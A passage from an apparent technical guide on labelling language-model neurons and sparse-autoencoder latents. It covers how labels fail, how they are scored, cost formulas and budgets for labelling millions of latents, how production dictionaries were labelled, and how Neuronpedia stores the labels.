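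Some neurons that appear to mix several meanings have a single meaning that the explainer described too narrowly. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" fired about as strongly when the auditors replaced each adjective with its opposite, such as "negligible" with "drastic". It seems to respond to the size of a change, whether large or small. At least 6 of the 100 explanations missed an opposite in this way.

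Another neuron had the label "days of the week" but also fired on "Google" and "Facebook". These company names came after "on", as in "on Facebook", while the days that failed to activate the neuron did not. The neuron therefore probably responds to certain nouns after "on". It helps to compare the false positives with the false negatives before splitting a label in two.

Comparing a latent's labels across corpora can also reveal a broader meaning. One Pythia latent had labels about bacteria and disease on the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, but about computer viruses on GitHub code. Each label had a simulation score of at least 0.69 on its own corpus. The label "infection, biological or digital" would cover both meanings, though only a test on mixed text could show whether the latent fires equally on every kind of virus.

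### Labels that miss context outside the excerpt

These failures are easy to mistake for vagueness because the explainer names an ordinary word or its general subject when it can't see what sets this occurrence apart. They are probably not rare, since about a tenth of the latents in the larger Gemma SAE fired only in the longer recorded sequences.

If the explainer gets longer excerpts, the scorer needs them too. For example, a longer excerpt may let the explainer write the correct label, "names of characters who died earlier in the story". If the scorer still receives only 32 tokens, its excerpt shows the name but not whether the character has died. The correct label may then score worse than "names of characters", in which case a program that keeps the higher-scoring label will choose the wrong one.

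### Units better described by their output

The latent that makes Gemma write about reputation had a detection score of only 0.6. To check whether such a latent's effect is easier to describe, Paulo and colleagues had the subject model continue a set of prompts, once normally and once with the latent's activation altered. A language model then estimated how likely the label $z$ was given each text. The score is

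$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right],$$

so a label scores well if the altered text makes it more probable. A strong enough push can make any model repeat one word, which is trivially easy to describe, so they compared latents only at equal strength, measured by how far the push shifted the model's next-token predictions. Trained latents scored higher than latents from a random SAE, and higher than the same latents with random labels.

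Labels written from activating contexts are a poor guide to how neurons affect a model's output. In the second half of the 2023 audit, Huang and colleagues took prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the values of selected neurons with their values from the same prompt about 2000. If the neurons carried the year, GPT-2 XL should have answered 2001. They ran similar tests for several concepts. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations changed the answers about as often as neurons chosen at random, except for those labelled as numbers, which changed them somewhat more often. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts changed the answers far more often than either group. No single neuron was enough to change the answer in any task.

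The labels that Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote from output evidence describe a unit's effects on the model's output better than labels written from activating contexts do. On Gemma's residual-stream latents, they were only 3.5 percentage points worse at predicting which inputs activate the unit. One latent has the context label "references to political events and milestones", but the tokens it promotes concern days, weeks and months. Neither description is wrong, but this latent would work poorly for steering the model towards politics.

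### How often each failure occurs

In *DECODE* (November 2026), Kim and colleagues tried to sort all 16,384 latents of one Gemma 2 9B SAE by how their labels fail. For each latent, they collected 20 contexts from across the activation range, labels from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), and three scores for every label. Three researchers experienced with SAEs each spent about two hours assigning latents to categories, and a classifier trained on their decisions assigned the rest.

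| Category | Meaning | Share, across the three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels match the pattern | 45–51% |
| Noisy activation | The contexts have no coherent pattern | 43–46% |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared spelling or word part | 0.4–7% |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 1–4% |
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.1–0.3% |

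Four of the five categories are failures, and incoherent splitting is the only one of those four that no test on a single latent can detect. For example, one latent fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while another fires on "state". Each label looks accurate on its own. Only someone who compares the two will notice that the first latent has an arbitrary exception for "state". Kim and colleagues find candidate pairs by looking for latents with similar decoder directions.

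The percentages are rough. Each expert placed only 85 to 106 latents in a final category by hand. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 latents, which one of them labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' own decisions had an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 across the five categories, and the classifier's had 0.23 to 0.29. The near-even split between well-explained and noisy latents may also be partly due to the system's default settings, which send latents with low average scores straight to the failure stage and use a cut-off meant to roughly balance the two groups. Excluding the split pairs, the experts called 26% to 29% of the latents they examined noisy, but those latents were not a random sample either, so the true share remains uncertain.

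Automatic filtering worked poorly with scores alone. A version of the system that used only score thresholds and similarity between latents recognised 10% of the noisy latents in the reference set and passed 58% of them as well-explained. The experts' sessions recovered 67% to 87%. The order in which people read the evidence also mattered. One expert looked at the explainers' common phrases before the contexts and later reversed three verdicts. For a latent with the phrase "missing", this expert first found few matches, then noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted". The two experts who read the contexts first made no such reversals.

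Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their noisy category may include latents that have several meanings or are best described by their output. It is therefore worth grouping a latent's contexts and looking at the tokens it promotes before discarding it as noise.

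## What it costs to label one unit and one million

At late-2026 list prices, writing one label costs about 0.03 cents with a small explainer model and about 2 cents with a frontier one. Labeling a million latents therefore costs $265 with the small model and $21,200 with the frontier one. Testing the labels often costs more than writing them.

### The cost formula

The total cost $C$ of labelling $U$ units is

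$$C = R + U k\,(T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}) + S,$$

where $R$ is the cost of recording activations, $k$ is the number of candidate labels per unit, and $S$ is the cost of scoring. Each call to the explainer uses $T_{\text{in}}$ input tokens and $T_{\text{out}}$ output tokens, at prices $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token. A neuron that needs separate labels for its positive and negative activations counts as two units.

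The input tokens break down further:

$$T_{\text{in}} = F + n L \varphi.$$

Here $F$ is the number of tokens in the instructions and worked examples, which are the same in every call, $n$ is the number of excerpts, and $L$ is the number of tokens in each. The format multiplies the excerpts' token count by $\varphi$, which is about 1.1 for marked text, 1.6 for marked text with listed values and 4 for a column of tokens and values. Forty excerpts of 32 tokens with marks and values come to about 2,100 tokens, and 400 tokens of instructions bring the prompt to 2,500. This count is approximate because the explainer may split the same text into more or fewer tokens than the subject model does.

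The cost of recording activations hardly depends on how many latents one labels. Running a 9-billion-parameter model over 10 million tokens takes about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, or half an hour on a GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ per second. Running the SAE and writing the files add to that, but the whole job still costs a few dollars. Someone who wants to label a single latent will spend far more on recording than on the label, unless a site like Neuronpedia already has the activations. For a million latents, recording is a negligible part of the total cost.

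### Checking the formula against published bills

In July 2024, EleutherAI measured an average of 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per label. The instructions took up 397 of the input tokens and the excerpts the other 566. EleutherAI put the cost of a million labels at $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the time, GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so the formula gives $162. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 and $15, so the formula gives $3,339.

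Transluce's bill from October 2024 was much larger because of the number of candidates. To label the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Choi and colleagues used 50.8 billion input tokens and 595 million output tokens, at a cost of $15,951. They generated 25 candidates for each of a neuron's two signs, so the explainer received

$$458{,}752 \times 2 \times 25 = 22.9 \text{ million}$$

calls. Each call therefore used about 2,200 input tokens and 26 output tokens. The bill matches prices of $0.30 and $1.20 per million tokens almost to the cent. These are double the ordinary prices of GPT-4o mini, because OpenAI charged more for fine-tuned versions. Input accounted for more than 95% of the bill.

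Scoring the candidates cost another $5,174, for 2,891 GPU-hours at about $1.79 each. The total is $0.046 per neuron, or $46,000 per million. This excludes the cost of training the explainer and scorer, and of recording. At the same rate, the 128 GPU-hours that Transluce's guide gives for recording would cost about $230, or 1% of the total.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that their setup would cost $200 per million latents, but don't say what price per token they assumed. Their 40 excerpts of 32 tokens come to 1,280 tokens per latent before any marks or instructions, so the price can't have been more than about $0.16 per million tokens. For the full prompt of roughly 2,500 tokens, it would have to be about $0.08 per million.

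The $200 estimate is hard to reconcile with the scoring costs in the same paper, which imply about $0.34 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 70B, the explainer model. At that price, a million labels would cost about $860. Perhaps the $200 estimate counts only the plain excerpts and uses a smaller model's price. For example, a million latents at 1,280 tokens each would cost $192 at GPT-4o mini's input price. The higher figure is the better one for budgeting this setup with a 70B model.

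*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) gives a more recent figure of $0.0235 per latent for writing and testing a label. The latents come from cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs whose latents can write to several later layers. The explainer, GPT-5.2, receives about 4,000 input tokens per latent, including 40 top-activating excerpts, and writes about 200 output tokens. GPT-5 mini then tests the label, using 22,650 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens.

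We can reproduce this total from the list prices of the time, which were $1.75 and $14 per million tokens for GPT-5.2 and $0.25 and $2 for GPT-5 mini:

| Step | Input | Output | Total per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining with GPT-5.2 | $0.0070 | $0.0028 | $0.0098 |
| Testing with GPT-5 mini | $0.0057 | $0.0080 | $0.0137 |

Testing with GPT-5 mini cost more than explaining with GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5 mini cost a seventh as much per token. Output made up 29% of the explaining cost, compared with 4% for Transluce, because GPT-5.2 wrote more and its output tokens cost eight times as much as its input tokens. At this rate, labelling and testing all 524,288 latents of Chen and colleagues' Llama transcoder would cost $12,321. They avoid this expense by labelling only the latents that matter for a given task.

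### A budget at late-2026 prices

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists four current models with a wide range of prices. The table below gives the cost of labeling a million latents once each, with 2,500 input tokens per call. The "label only" columns assume 30 output tokens. The last column assumes 1,000 output tokens, to allow for an explainer that reasons before answering, because providers charge for reasoning as output. "Batch" means the half-price rate for requests that can wait.

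| Explainer | Input / output price per million tokens | Label only | Label only, batch | With reasoning, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $265 | $133 | $375 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $5,300 | $2,650 | $7,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $10,600 | $5,300 | $15,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $21,200 | $10,600 | $30,000 |

OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, the same as Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra at $10 and $50, a quarter more than Fable.

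Labeling has become somewhat cheaper since 2024, but the main change is that the same money now pays for a much stronger model. Labeling a million latents with EleutherAI's 963-token prompt would cost $111 with Haiku 5.5, compared with $162 with GPT-4o mini in 2024. With Sonnet 5.5 it would cost $2,226, two thirds of the cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Reasoning changes the budget more than any other setting in the table. It nearly triples the cost for every model, and with Fable it adds $19,400 to the batch price. A researcher considering it should first label a few hundred latents with and without reasoning, compare the labels, and check the actual token counts in the provider's usage records, because the 1,000 tokens assumed here could easily be several times too high or too low.

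One Fable label costs as much as 4 from Sonnet or 80 from Haiku. The published evidence favours spending the money on more candidate labels rather than on a stronger model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored barely higher than Llama 70B's, while candidates for a single neuron can differ enormously. But nobody seems to have compared 80 Haiku labels with one Fable label, and extra candidates are useful only if one can afford to score them.

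For a single latent, none of these differences matter. Twenty-five candidates from Fable would cost about 53 cents. The human expert in Choi and colleagues' study took 3.6 minutes per neuron, which would cost $1.80 at $30 an hour.

### Why scoring can cost more than explaining

An explainer reads a latent's contexts once and writes one label. A scorer has to judge many contexts separately, usually a few per call, and every call repeats the instructions and worked examples. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of testing labels for 100,000 latents on 100 contexts each:

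| Score | Input tokens per latent | Output tokens per latent | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,000 | – | $50 (embedding model) | – |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Scoring a million latents with both detection and fuzzing on Llama 70B would cost $12,640, which is 63 times the $200 that Paulo and colleagues give for explaining them and about 15 times our estimate of $860. Their experiments used 200 contexts per latent, which would double the scoring cost.

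Simulation costs so much more because the scorer has to predict a value for every token. The all-at-once method gets all the predictions for a context from a single pass by reading the probabilities the scorer assigns to each possible value. Providers of the leading closed models don't reveal these probabilities for the tokens in a prompt, so those models have to write out the values token by token. Doing this costs about five times as much with Llama and seven times as much with Claude.

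EleutherAI's 2024 figures put detection or fuzzing at $125 per million latents with GPT-4o mini, less than the $160 for explaining, but the $125 covers only one call with five contexts per latent. EleutherAI's own detection test used 50 activating and 20 non-activating contexts per latent, which takes 14 calls and would cost $1,750 per million, about 11 times as much as explaining. Its headline estimate of $8,500 for 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is likewise close to the price of one explanation and one five-context call per latent. With the full detection test, the total would be about $58,000.

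Scoring also cost more than explaining when Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) labelled 540 latents with GPT-4.1 in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. They spent about $5 on explanations and $45 on scoring, which used 100 contexts for detection and 100 for fuzzing. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. If it was also the scorer, Paulo and colleagues' token counts give an estimate of $42 for scoring, close enough to the actual amount to make those counts a good basis for a budget.

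The explanations cost nearly a cent each, about twice what a 2,500-token prompt would cost at those prices. This is probably because Andrylie and colleagues selected latents that fire on more than 10% of the tokens in some language, which makes a prompt that lists the value of every active token much longer.

At current prices, running detection and fuzzing on 100 contexts each for a million latents would cost about $1,950 with Haiku 5.5 in batch mode, $39,000 with Sonnet 5.5 and $156,000 with Fable 5.2. The choice of scorer therefore matters at least as much to the budget as the choice of explainer. Explaining with Sonnet and scoring with Haiku would cost about $4,600 in total, compared with about $41,700 for using Sonnet for both.

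There is some evidence that a cheaper scorer is good enough. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores for the same labels. Smaller scorers gave lower scores, but EleutherAI found that these correlated with the scores of larger models, and suggested that one could estimate a calibration curve between them. A small scorer is more useful for ranking labels than for comparing their scores with published ones. But it may have trouble applying a precise label with several conditions, which would bias the ranking towards simple labels.

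### Spending less on scoring

A random sample is enough to estimate the average quality of a million labels. Scores for individual latents have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a sample of 1,000 estimates the average with a standard error of 0.005. Running detection and fuzzing on 1,000 latents would cost about $13 with Llama 70B at Paulo and colleagues' prices. But a sample can't identify which of the other 999,000 labels are bad.

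To check every label, Paulo and colleagues suggest starting with the embedding score and spending more on the labels that score poorly. The first step would cost $500 per million latents, but the score's rank correlation with human ratings is only 0.32, so it would pass many bad labels and flag many good ones.

Using fewer contexts per label also saves money but makes each score noisier. If a label has a true accuracy $q$, the standard error from $m$ contexts is

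$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m}},$$

so halving the error takes four times as many contexts. For an accuracy of 0.74, the error is 0.10 with 20 contexts and 0.04 with 100.

This trade-off matters most when there are many candidate labels per latent. Writing 25 candidates for each of a million latents costs about $3,300 with Haiku in batch mode. Running detection on 100 contexts per candidate would add $22,800, while using 20 contexts would add $4,600. A reasonable compromise is to test every candidate on 20 contexts, then test the best two or three on 100 more. This also reduces the chance of selecting a mediocre label by luck.

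Transluce trained its own scorer, which made choosing among candidate labels affordable. Testing 22.9 million candidates on 25 contexts each took 573 million predictions and cost $5,174, or about 110,000 predictions per dollar. The same job would have cost about $206,000 at the price Paulo and colleagues give for all-at-once simulation with Llama 70B. Choi and colleagues estimate that testing only the winning labels would take 116 GPU-hours, or about $210, so nearly all of their scoring bill went towards choosing among candidates.

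### Batch discounts and prompt caching

Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price for batch requests. Batching suits labelling well, because the results aren't needed immediately and each latent can be labelled independently. It suits methods that revise a label in rounds less well, since each round needs the results of the previous one. InterpAgent, which cost 34 times as much per latent as a single pass, would have to wait for several batches in sequence.

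Prompt caching stores the processed beginning of a prompt, so that later prompts starting with exactly the same text can reuse it at a discount. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. Reusing the stored text costs 10% of the normal input price with Haiku 5.5, 5% with Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and 2.5% with Fable 5.2. These discounts combine with the batch discount.

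Caching saves little on explanations. The instructions make up only 400 of the 2,500 input tokens in our example, so caching them would cut the input cost by at most 16%. Putting several latents in one prompt has the same limit. It could even raise the cost with Haiku, whose prices are five times higher for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, or about 47 latents.

Scoring benefits more from caching. In Paulo and colleagues' detection test, 11,900 of the 17,000 input tokens are repeated text that could be cached. With Sonnet's discount, this would cut the input cost by about two thirds, ignoring the small cost of storing the text. However, providers have typically required a cached passage to be at least about 1,000 tokens long, and the repeated part of each detection prompt is only about 600. The simplest solution is to put more contexts in each call. With 20 contexts per call instead of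 5, the scorer would read about 8,100 tokens per latent without any caching, less than half of the original 17,000. It is worth checking on a few hundred latents that the scorer is still as accurate with the longer list.

Caching can also make extra candidates much cheaper, provided that they come from the same prompt. Twenty-five candidates from one 2,500-token prompt with Sonnet would cost as much in input as

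$$1.25 + 24 \times 0.05 = 2.45$$

ordinary prompts, a tenth of the normal price. Choi and colleagues instead varied the prompt for every candidate, which rules out most of the saving. Five different prompts with five candidates each would cost as much in input as 7.25 ordinary prompts and keep some of the variety. The candidates for each prompt would have to come within five minutes of one another, and the first call would have to finish storing the text before the others began.

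### Hosted and local models

A researcher can also run an open-weight model on her own or rented GPUs. EleutherAI timed a compressed version of Llama 3 70B on one NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. Writing a label took 3.14 seconds, so writing a million labels one after another would take 36 days. Scoring five contexts took 4.29 seconds, so the full 70-context detection test would take a minute per latent, or nearly two years for a million.

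Processing requests one at a time wastes most of a GPU's capacity. Even at $0.50 an hour, renting a GPU for 36 days would cost $436, more than the $160 that EleutherAI gives for GPT-4o mini. Software for running language models can process many requests together, which makes each answer a little slower but greatly increases the number of answers per hour. Splitting the latents among several GPUs also saves time but doesn't reduce the cost.

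Software can greatly affect how long scoring takes. Choi and colleagues' fine-tuned 8B scorer took about 0.018 seconds of A100 time per context. Chen, who examined the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, also ran an 8B model as a simulator, but with the original all-at-once prompt. Processing 11,590 sequences took 2 hours and 10 minutes on an H200, a newer and faster GPU, or about 0.67 seconds per sequence, 37 times as long. The longer prompt accounts for part of the difference, but the GPU was also only 4.6% busy on average, because the run spent most of its time sorting through long lists of probabilities on the CPU. Chen notes that reading only the eleven values needed would avoid this.

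At current prices, renting a GPU to run a 70B explainer is unlikely to save money over Haiku 5.5, but renting one for a well-trained 8B explainer could. Haiku 5.5 labels a million latents for $133 in batch mode, which would pay for about 66 hours on a GPU that rents for $2 an hour. To label them all in that time, the GPU would have to read about 10,500 tokens per second. A 70B model needs roughly 140 billion operations per token, so this speed would take about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, more than most single GPUs sustain. An 8B model needs about a ninth as many, which a single GPU could sustain comfortably.

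Transluce chose its explainer for speed rather than price. Its fine-tuned 8B model scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, but Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for their database because it produced labels faster than the 8B model did on the GPUs they had.

Local models have other advantages. They give access to the probabilities that all-at-once simulation needs, the activating texts never leave the researcher's machines, and the models remain available. When Chen wanted to repeat some stored fuzzing tests, Chen could rerun the Llama scorer from its published weights, but Google had retired the other scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen had to use Gemma 3 27B instead.

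## Labelling the dictionaries of production models

Large dictionaries usually have far more latents than labels. Some developers label a random sample to check that the SAE has learned something sensible, some label every latent that fires, and others write a label only when somebody needs it. There is the least published detail about closed models, whose developers keep the weights, and often the training text, private.

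### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the production version of Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| SAE | Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
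| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest SAE has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. Fewer than 300 latents fire on an average token, so 10 million tokens contain at most 3 billion firings, or an average of about 255 per live latent in the largest SAE. Firing rates are very uneven, so most of those latents probably fired much less often. Labelling them all would require recording activations on more tokens.

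Templeton and colleagues compared randomly sampled latents with neurons using the pipeline from Anthropic's 2023 study, in which the explainer saw 49 examples from across the activation range. They also examined four latents chosen for their simple meanings, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus rated how well each latent's label fitted about 1,000 of its activations. The scale, printed in a 2026 reissue of the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, runs from 0 (irrelevant to the whole context) to 3 (cleanly identifies the activating text). The labels fitted strong activations closely.

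Such ratings measure only precision. Templeton and colleagues found recall harder to measure, because it is difficult to produce text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge through the model in several languages. Each time, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent.

Labelling another latent, from the smallest SAE, took several rounds of testing. It fired on a Python variable misspelled as "rihgt". The researchers tried the same mistake in C and Scheme, where the latent fired, and in an English sentence, where it didn't. These tests fit the label "typos in code", but the latent also fired on a division by zero and on invalid input to a function, so they settled on a broad variety of errors in code. When they gave Claude a correct program and fixed the latent at three times its maximum activation,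 Claude made up an error message. An explainer working from a single prompt could reach the same label only if its contexts happened to include several kinds of error.

A second latent fires on the names of functions that add numbers, including a function that calls another function to do the addition. The evidence for this label is in the function definitions, which a short excerpt around the call could easily cut off.

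Anthropic did not publish Sonnet's size and left the units off some plots. It also used a simplified tokenizer, so the token boundaries in the published examples may differ from those the model processed.

According to a comparison by He and colleagues, OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-4 have 128,000, 1 million and 16 million latents. They read the residual stream about five sixths of the way through the model. OpenAI's researchers explained the latents with the word patterns described earlier. Because the weights of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet are private, outsiders can't test a label by running new text through either model and have to rely on the examples the companies published.

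### Open-weight models

In September 2024, Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, labelled every live latent of an SAE for Llama 3 8B Instruct. According to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Claude wrote the labels from examples across the activation range. Examples typically ended at the activating token, so Claude could not base a label on later text.

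Goodfire scored the labels with two tests. In the easier test, a language model used the label to pick the activating text from a pair. In the harder test, the model used the label to tell the labelled latent apart from the ten latents with the most similar labels. It received four examples, only one of which activated the right latent, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The harder test is useful for a large dictionary, where many latents may have a label like "plural nouns".

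The pipeline worked poorly on many of the most influential latents, which often fire on punctuation or on a chat model's special tokens. Claude tended to label these latents by the token, although Goodfire thinks they store information about the preceding context. Goodfire does not report the number of latents or the version of Claude. The company removed many harmful latents from the public interface and offered safety researchers access on request.

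He and colleagues took the opposite approach with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained two SAEs (with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents) at each of 128 places in the model, for a total of 256 SAEs and about 21 million latents. GPT-4o labelled 768 latents from the 20 contexts that activated each one most strongly, and rated how clear each pattern was. Only half of the 768 came from the SAE design they released, because they were comparing it with an older one. About 10% of the latents they checked by hand had no discernible pattern.

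Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is another public collection of SAEs. It covers every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and some layers of the 27B model. Most of the SAEs have between 16,000 and 128,000 latents, though a few have up to a million. Neuronpedia hosts them with default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote, according to *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

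Gemma Scope 2 covers the newer Gemma 3 models. Meng and colleagues checked the Neuronpedia labels of 200 random latents from one of its SAEs, which has about 262,000 latents and reads layer 31 of the 27B model. For 155 of them, the top-activating texts had no coherent pattern. The other 45 had a pattern, but the label described it accurately for only 23, or 11.5% of the sample.

This is much lower than the 45% to 51% that Kim and colleagues' experts counted as well-explained in a Gemma 2 SAE. The gap doesn't show that Gemma Scope 2 is worse, because the Gemma 2 SAE had only a sixteenth as many latents and the two groups used different contexts and standards. But it suggests that even if every latent in a dictionary has a label, few of those labels may be reliable.

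Meng and colleagues also noticed that latents with low index numbers were more likely to have a clear pattern and a good label. Gemma Scope 2 SAEs use Matryoshka training, which prioritizes lower-numbered latents when reconstructing the model's activations. Someone labelling only part of such a dictionary should probably start with the low-numbered latents.

### Labelling everything or labelling on demand

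A complete set of labels lets a researcher search for latents by topic. Without one, she can run text on the topic through the model and see which latents fire, but this misses any latent that her text doesn't activate. A complete set is also necessary for studying the dictionary as a whole, for example to count the latents that concern medicine.

Many projects instead start with a prompt and ask which latents produced the model's answer. In that case, a program can rank the latents by their effect on the output and send only the highest-ranked ones to the explainer. For cross-layer transcoders, which have latents that write to several later layers, Chen and colleagues estimate the effect of latent $f$ at token $t$ as

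$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \left(\Delta a_f(t)\,W_f^{(s)}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{h_s(t)}\mathcal{L}.$$

Here $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the difference in the latent's activation between the original prompt and an altered one, $W_f^{(s)}$ is the vector through which the latent writes to place $s$, and the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change at $s$. Computing all the scores takes about one forward and one backward pass, whereas testing the active latents one by one would take more than 4,000 forward passes.

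Prompts had an average of 4,188 active latents in Llama 3.2 1B and 5,190 in Gemma 2 2B. Chen and colleagues kept the top 100, so they needed 42 to 52 times fewer labels than labelling every active latent would have required. These figures count a latent once for each token on which it fires, but each latent needs only one label, so the actual number of labels is somewhat smaller for both the top 100 and the full set.

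The saving changes with many prompts, because the same latents keep reappearing. If latent $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of being among those kept for a random prompt, the expected number of labels after $N$ prompts is

$$\mathbb{E}[U(N)] = \sum_i \left(1-(1-p_i)^N\right).$$

The 2,000 prompts, at 100 latents each, needed about 4,400 labels for Llama and 4,000 for Gemma, compared with 200,000 if no labels were reused across prompts. That is about two new labels per prompt, so labelling for all 2,000 prompts would cost around $100, about as much as labelling every latent active in one of them. The full dictionaries have 524,288 latents for Llama and 425,984 for Gemma, more than 100 times the number that needed labels.

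This heavy reuse is partly due to the task, since all 2,000 prompts followed the same kind of template, in which two people interact and the model has to predict a name. A mixture of legal questions, poems and Python code would activate many more latents, so the list of labels would grow faster. Reuse would also reduce the work of labelling every active latent, so the ratio of 42 to 52 for a single prompt shouldn't be applied to a whole dataset.

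The budget of 100 latents also leaves out much of the computation. On the name task, the best selection of 100 recovered about 35% of Llama's original preference for the right name and 40% of Gemma's. With 800 latents, these figures rose to 76% and 90%. Cutting the budget to 50 removed a latent that fires on the "and" between two people's names, which the model presumably uses to recognise the pair. A small budget is enough to find the main contributors, but an auditor trying to rule out a hidden influence would need a larger one.

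If a program saves its labels, each latent has to be labelled only once. On-demand labelling doesn't get the half-price batch rate, but it costs more than labelling every live latent in a batch only if users request more than half of them. The main drawback is that someone exploring a prompt has to wait while the explainer writes each new label.

The two approaches also combine well. EleutherAI suggests using cheap methods to map the relevant latents and more expensive ones to examine them in detail. Goodfire did something similar in its interface, labelling every live latent in advance but displaying only those with the most influence on the token the user selected.

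### Filters before the first call

Some latents don't need an explainer. A program can find three kinds of them from the recorded activations, with little or no extra computation.

**Dead latents** have no activating contexts to show the explainer. In the largest Claude SAE, skipping them removes nearly 22 million of the 34 million latents, which would save about $5,800 even with a small explainer at late-2026 prices. The program should keep a list of the latents it skips, because some will be rare rather than dead and will fire in a later recording.

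**Positional latents** fire at certain places in a sequence whatever the text. An explainer that sees their contexts will look for a theme in unrelated passages. To find these latents in GPT-2 SAEs, EleutherAI recorded how often each latent fired at every position and computed the mutual information between firing and position. If $A$ is 1 when the latent fires and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the position, this is

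$$I(A;P) = \sum_{a,p} \Pr(a,p)\,\log\frac{\Pr(a,p)}{\Pr(a)\Pr(p)}.$$

The result is zero if the latent is equally likely to fire at every position, and grows as position better predicts whether it fires. Positional latents were more common in early layers but made up less than 0.1% of the latents in every layer.

The test can miss sparse latents, though, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of $A$, which is very small for a latent that rarely fires. EleutherAI mentions a cut-off of 0.05 from earlier work on neurons, but no latent that fires on less than 0.5% of tokens can reach it. Suppose a latent fires only on the first token of every 1,024-token sequence. Position predicts its firing perfectly, but $I(A;P)$ is only about 0.008 with natural logarithms. Dividing by the entropy of $A$ would fix this, giving 1 for this latent. The positions would then need to go into a few wide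 bins, because otherwise a latent with only 50 firings will look positional by chance.

**Single-token latents** fire on particular tokens in any context. EleutherAI finds them with the test described earlier, which places a latent's few activating tokens among random ones. Each token appears in two scrambled sentences, with up to 40 sentences per latent. The larger the share of sentences that still activate the latent, the less it depends on context. One of the cut-offs EleutherAI plotted was 90%.

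A program can label these latents from a template, such as "the token *forever*". But for a latent with 15 tokens, a list may be harder to read than the category they belong to, so it could be worth sending the list to an explainer without contexts. EleutherAI also searched for latents that fire after particular tokens, by counting distinct preceding tokens, and found only a handful.

Filtering out positional latents prevents labels that sound plausible but are completely wrong, though it saves almost no money because there are so few of these latents.

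### How Neuronpedia keeps labels

Most public labels are on Neuronpedia, which lets users search more than 50 million latents and other vectors. Its collection, including activations and explanations, takes up over five terabytes. Besides Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, the site lists Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen Scope, and SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Users can search for labels by meaning, or enter text to see which latents it activates most. They can also export the data, which is how Meng and colleagues got their labels and contexts.

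Neuronpedia records the explainer model and the method behind each label. Every method has its own page with its author, a short description, its settings and a link to the code. The method that adds promoted tokens to the prompt imitates Anthropic's labelling for the attribution graphs it used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Its page links to the exact lines in a fixed version of the code, so readers can still see how older labels were produced if the code later changes.

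One latent can have several labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku both wrote "consciousness" for a latent in layer 21 of Llama 3.1 8B. For the Gemma latent described earlier, one explainer wrote "con" and another wrote "science/tech". Keeping both labels is better than overwriting the older one, because users who see a disagreement know to look at the contexts themselves. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if both explainers received the same contexts.

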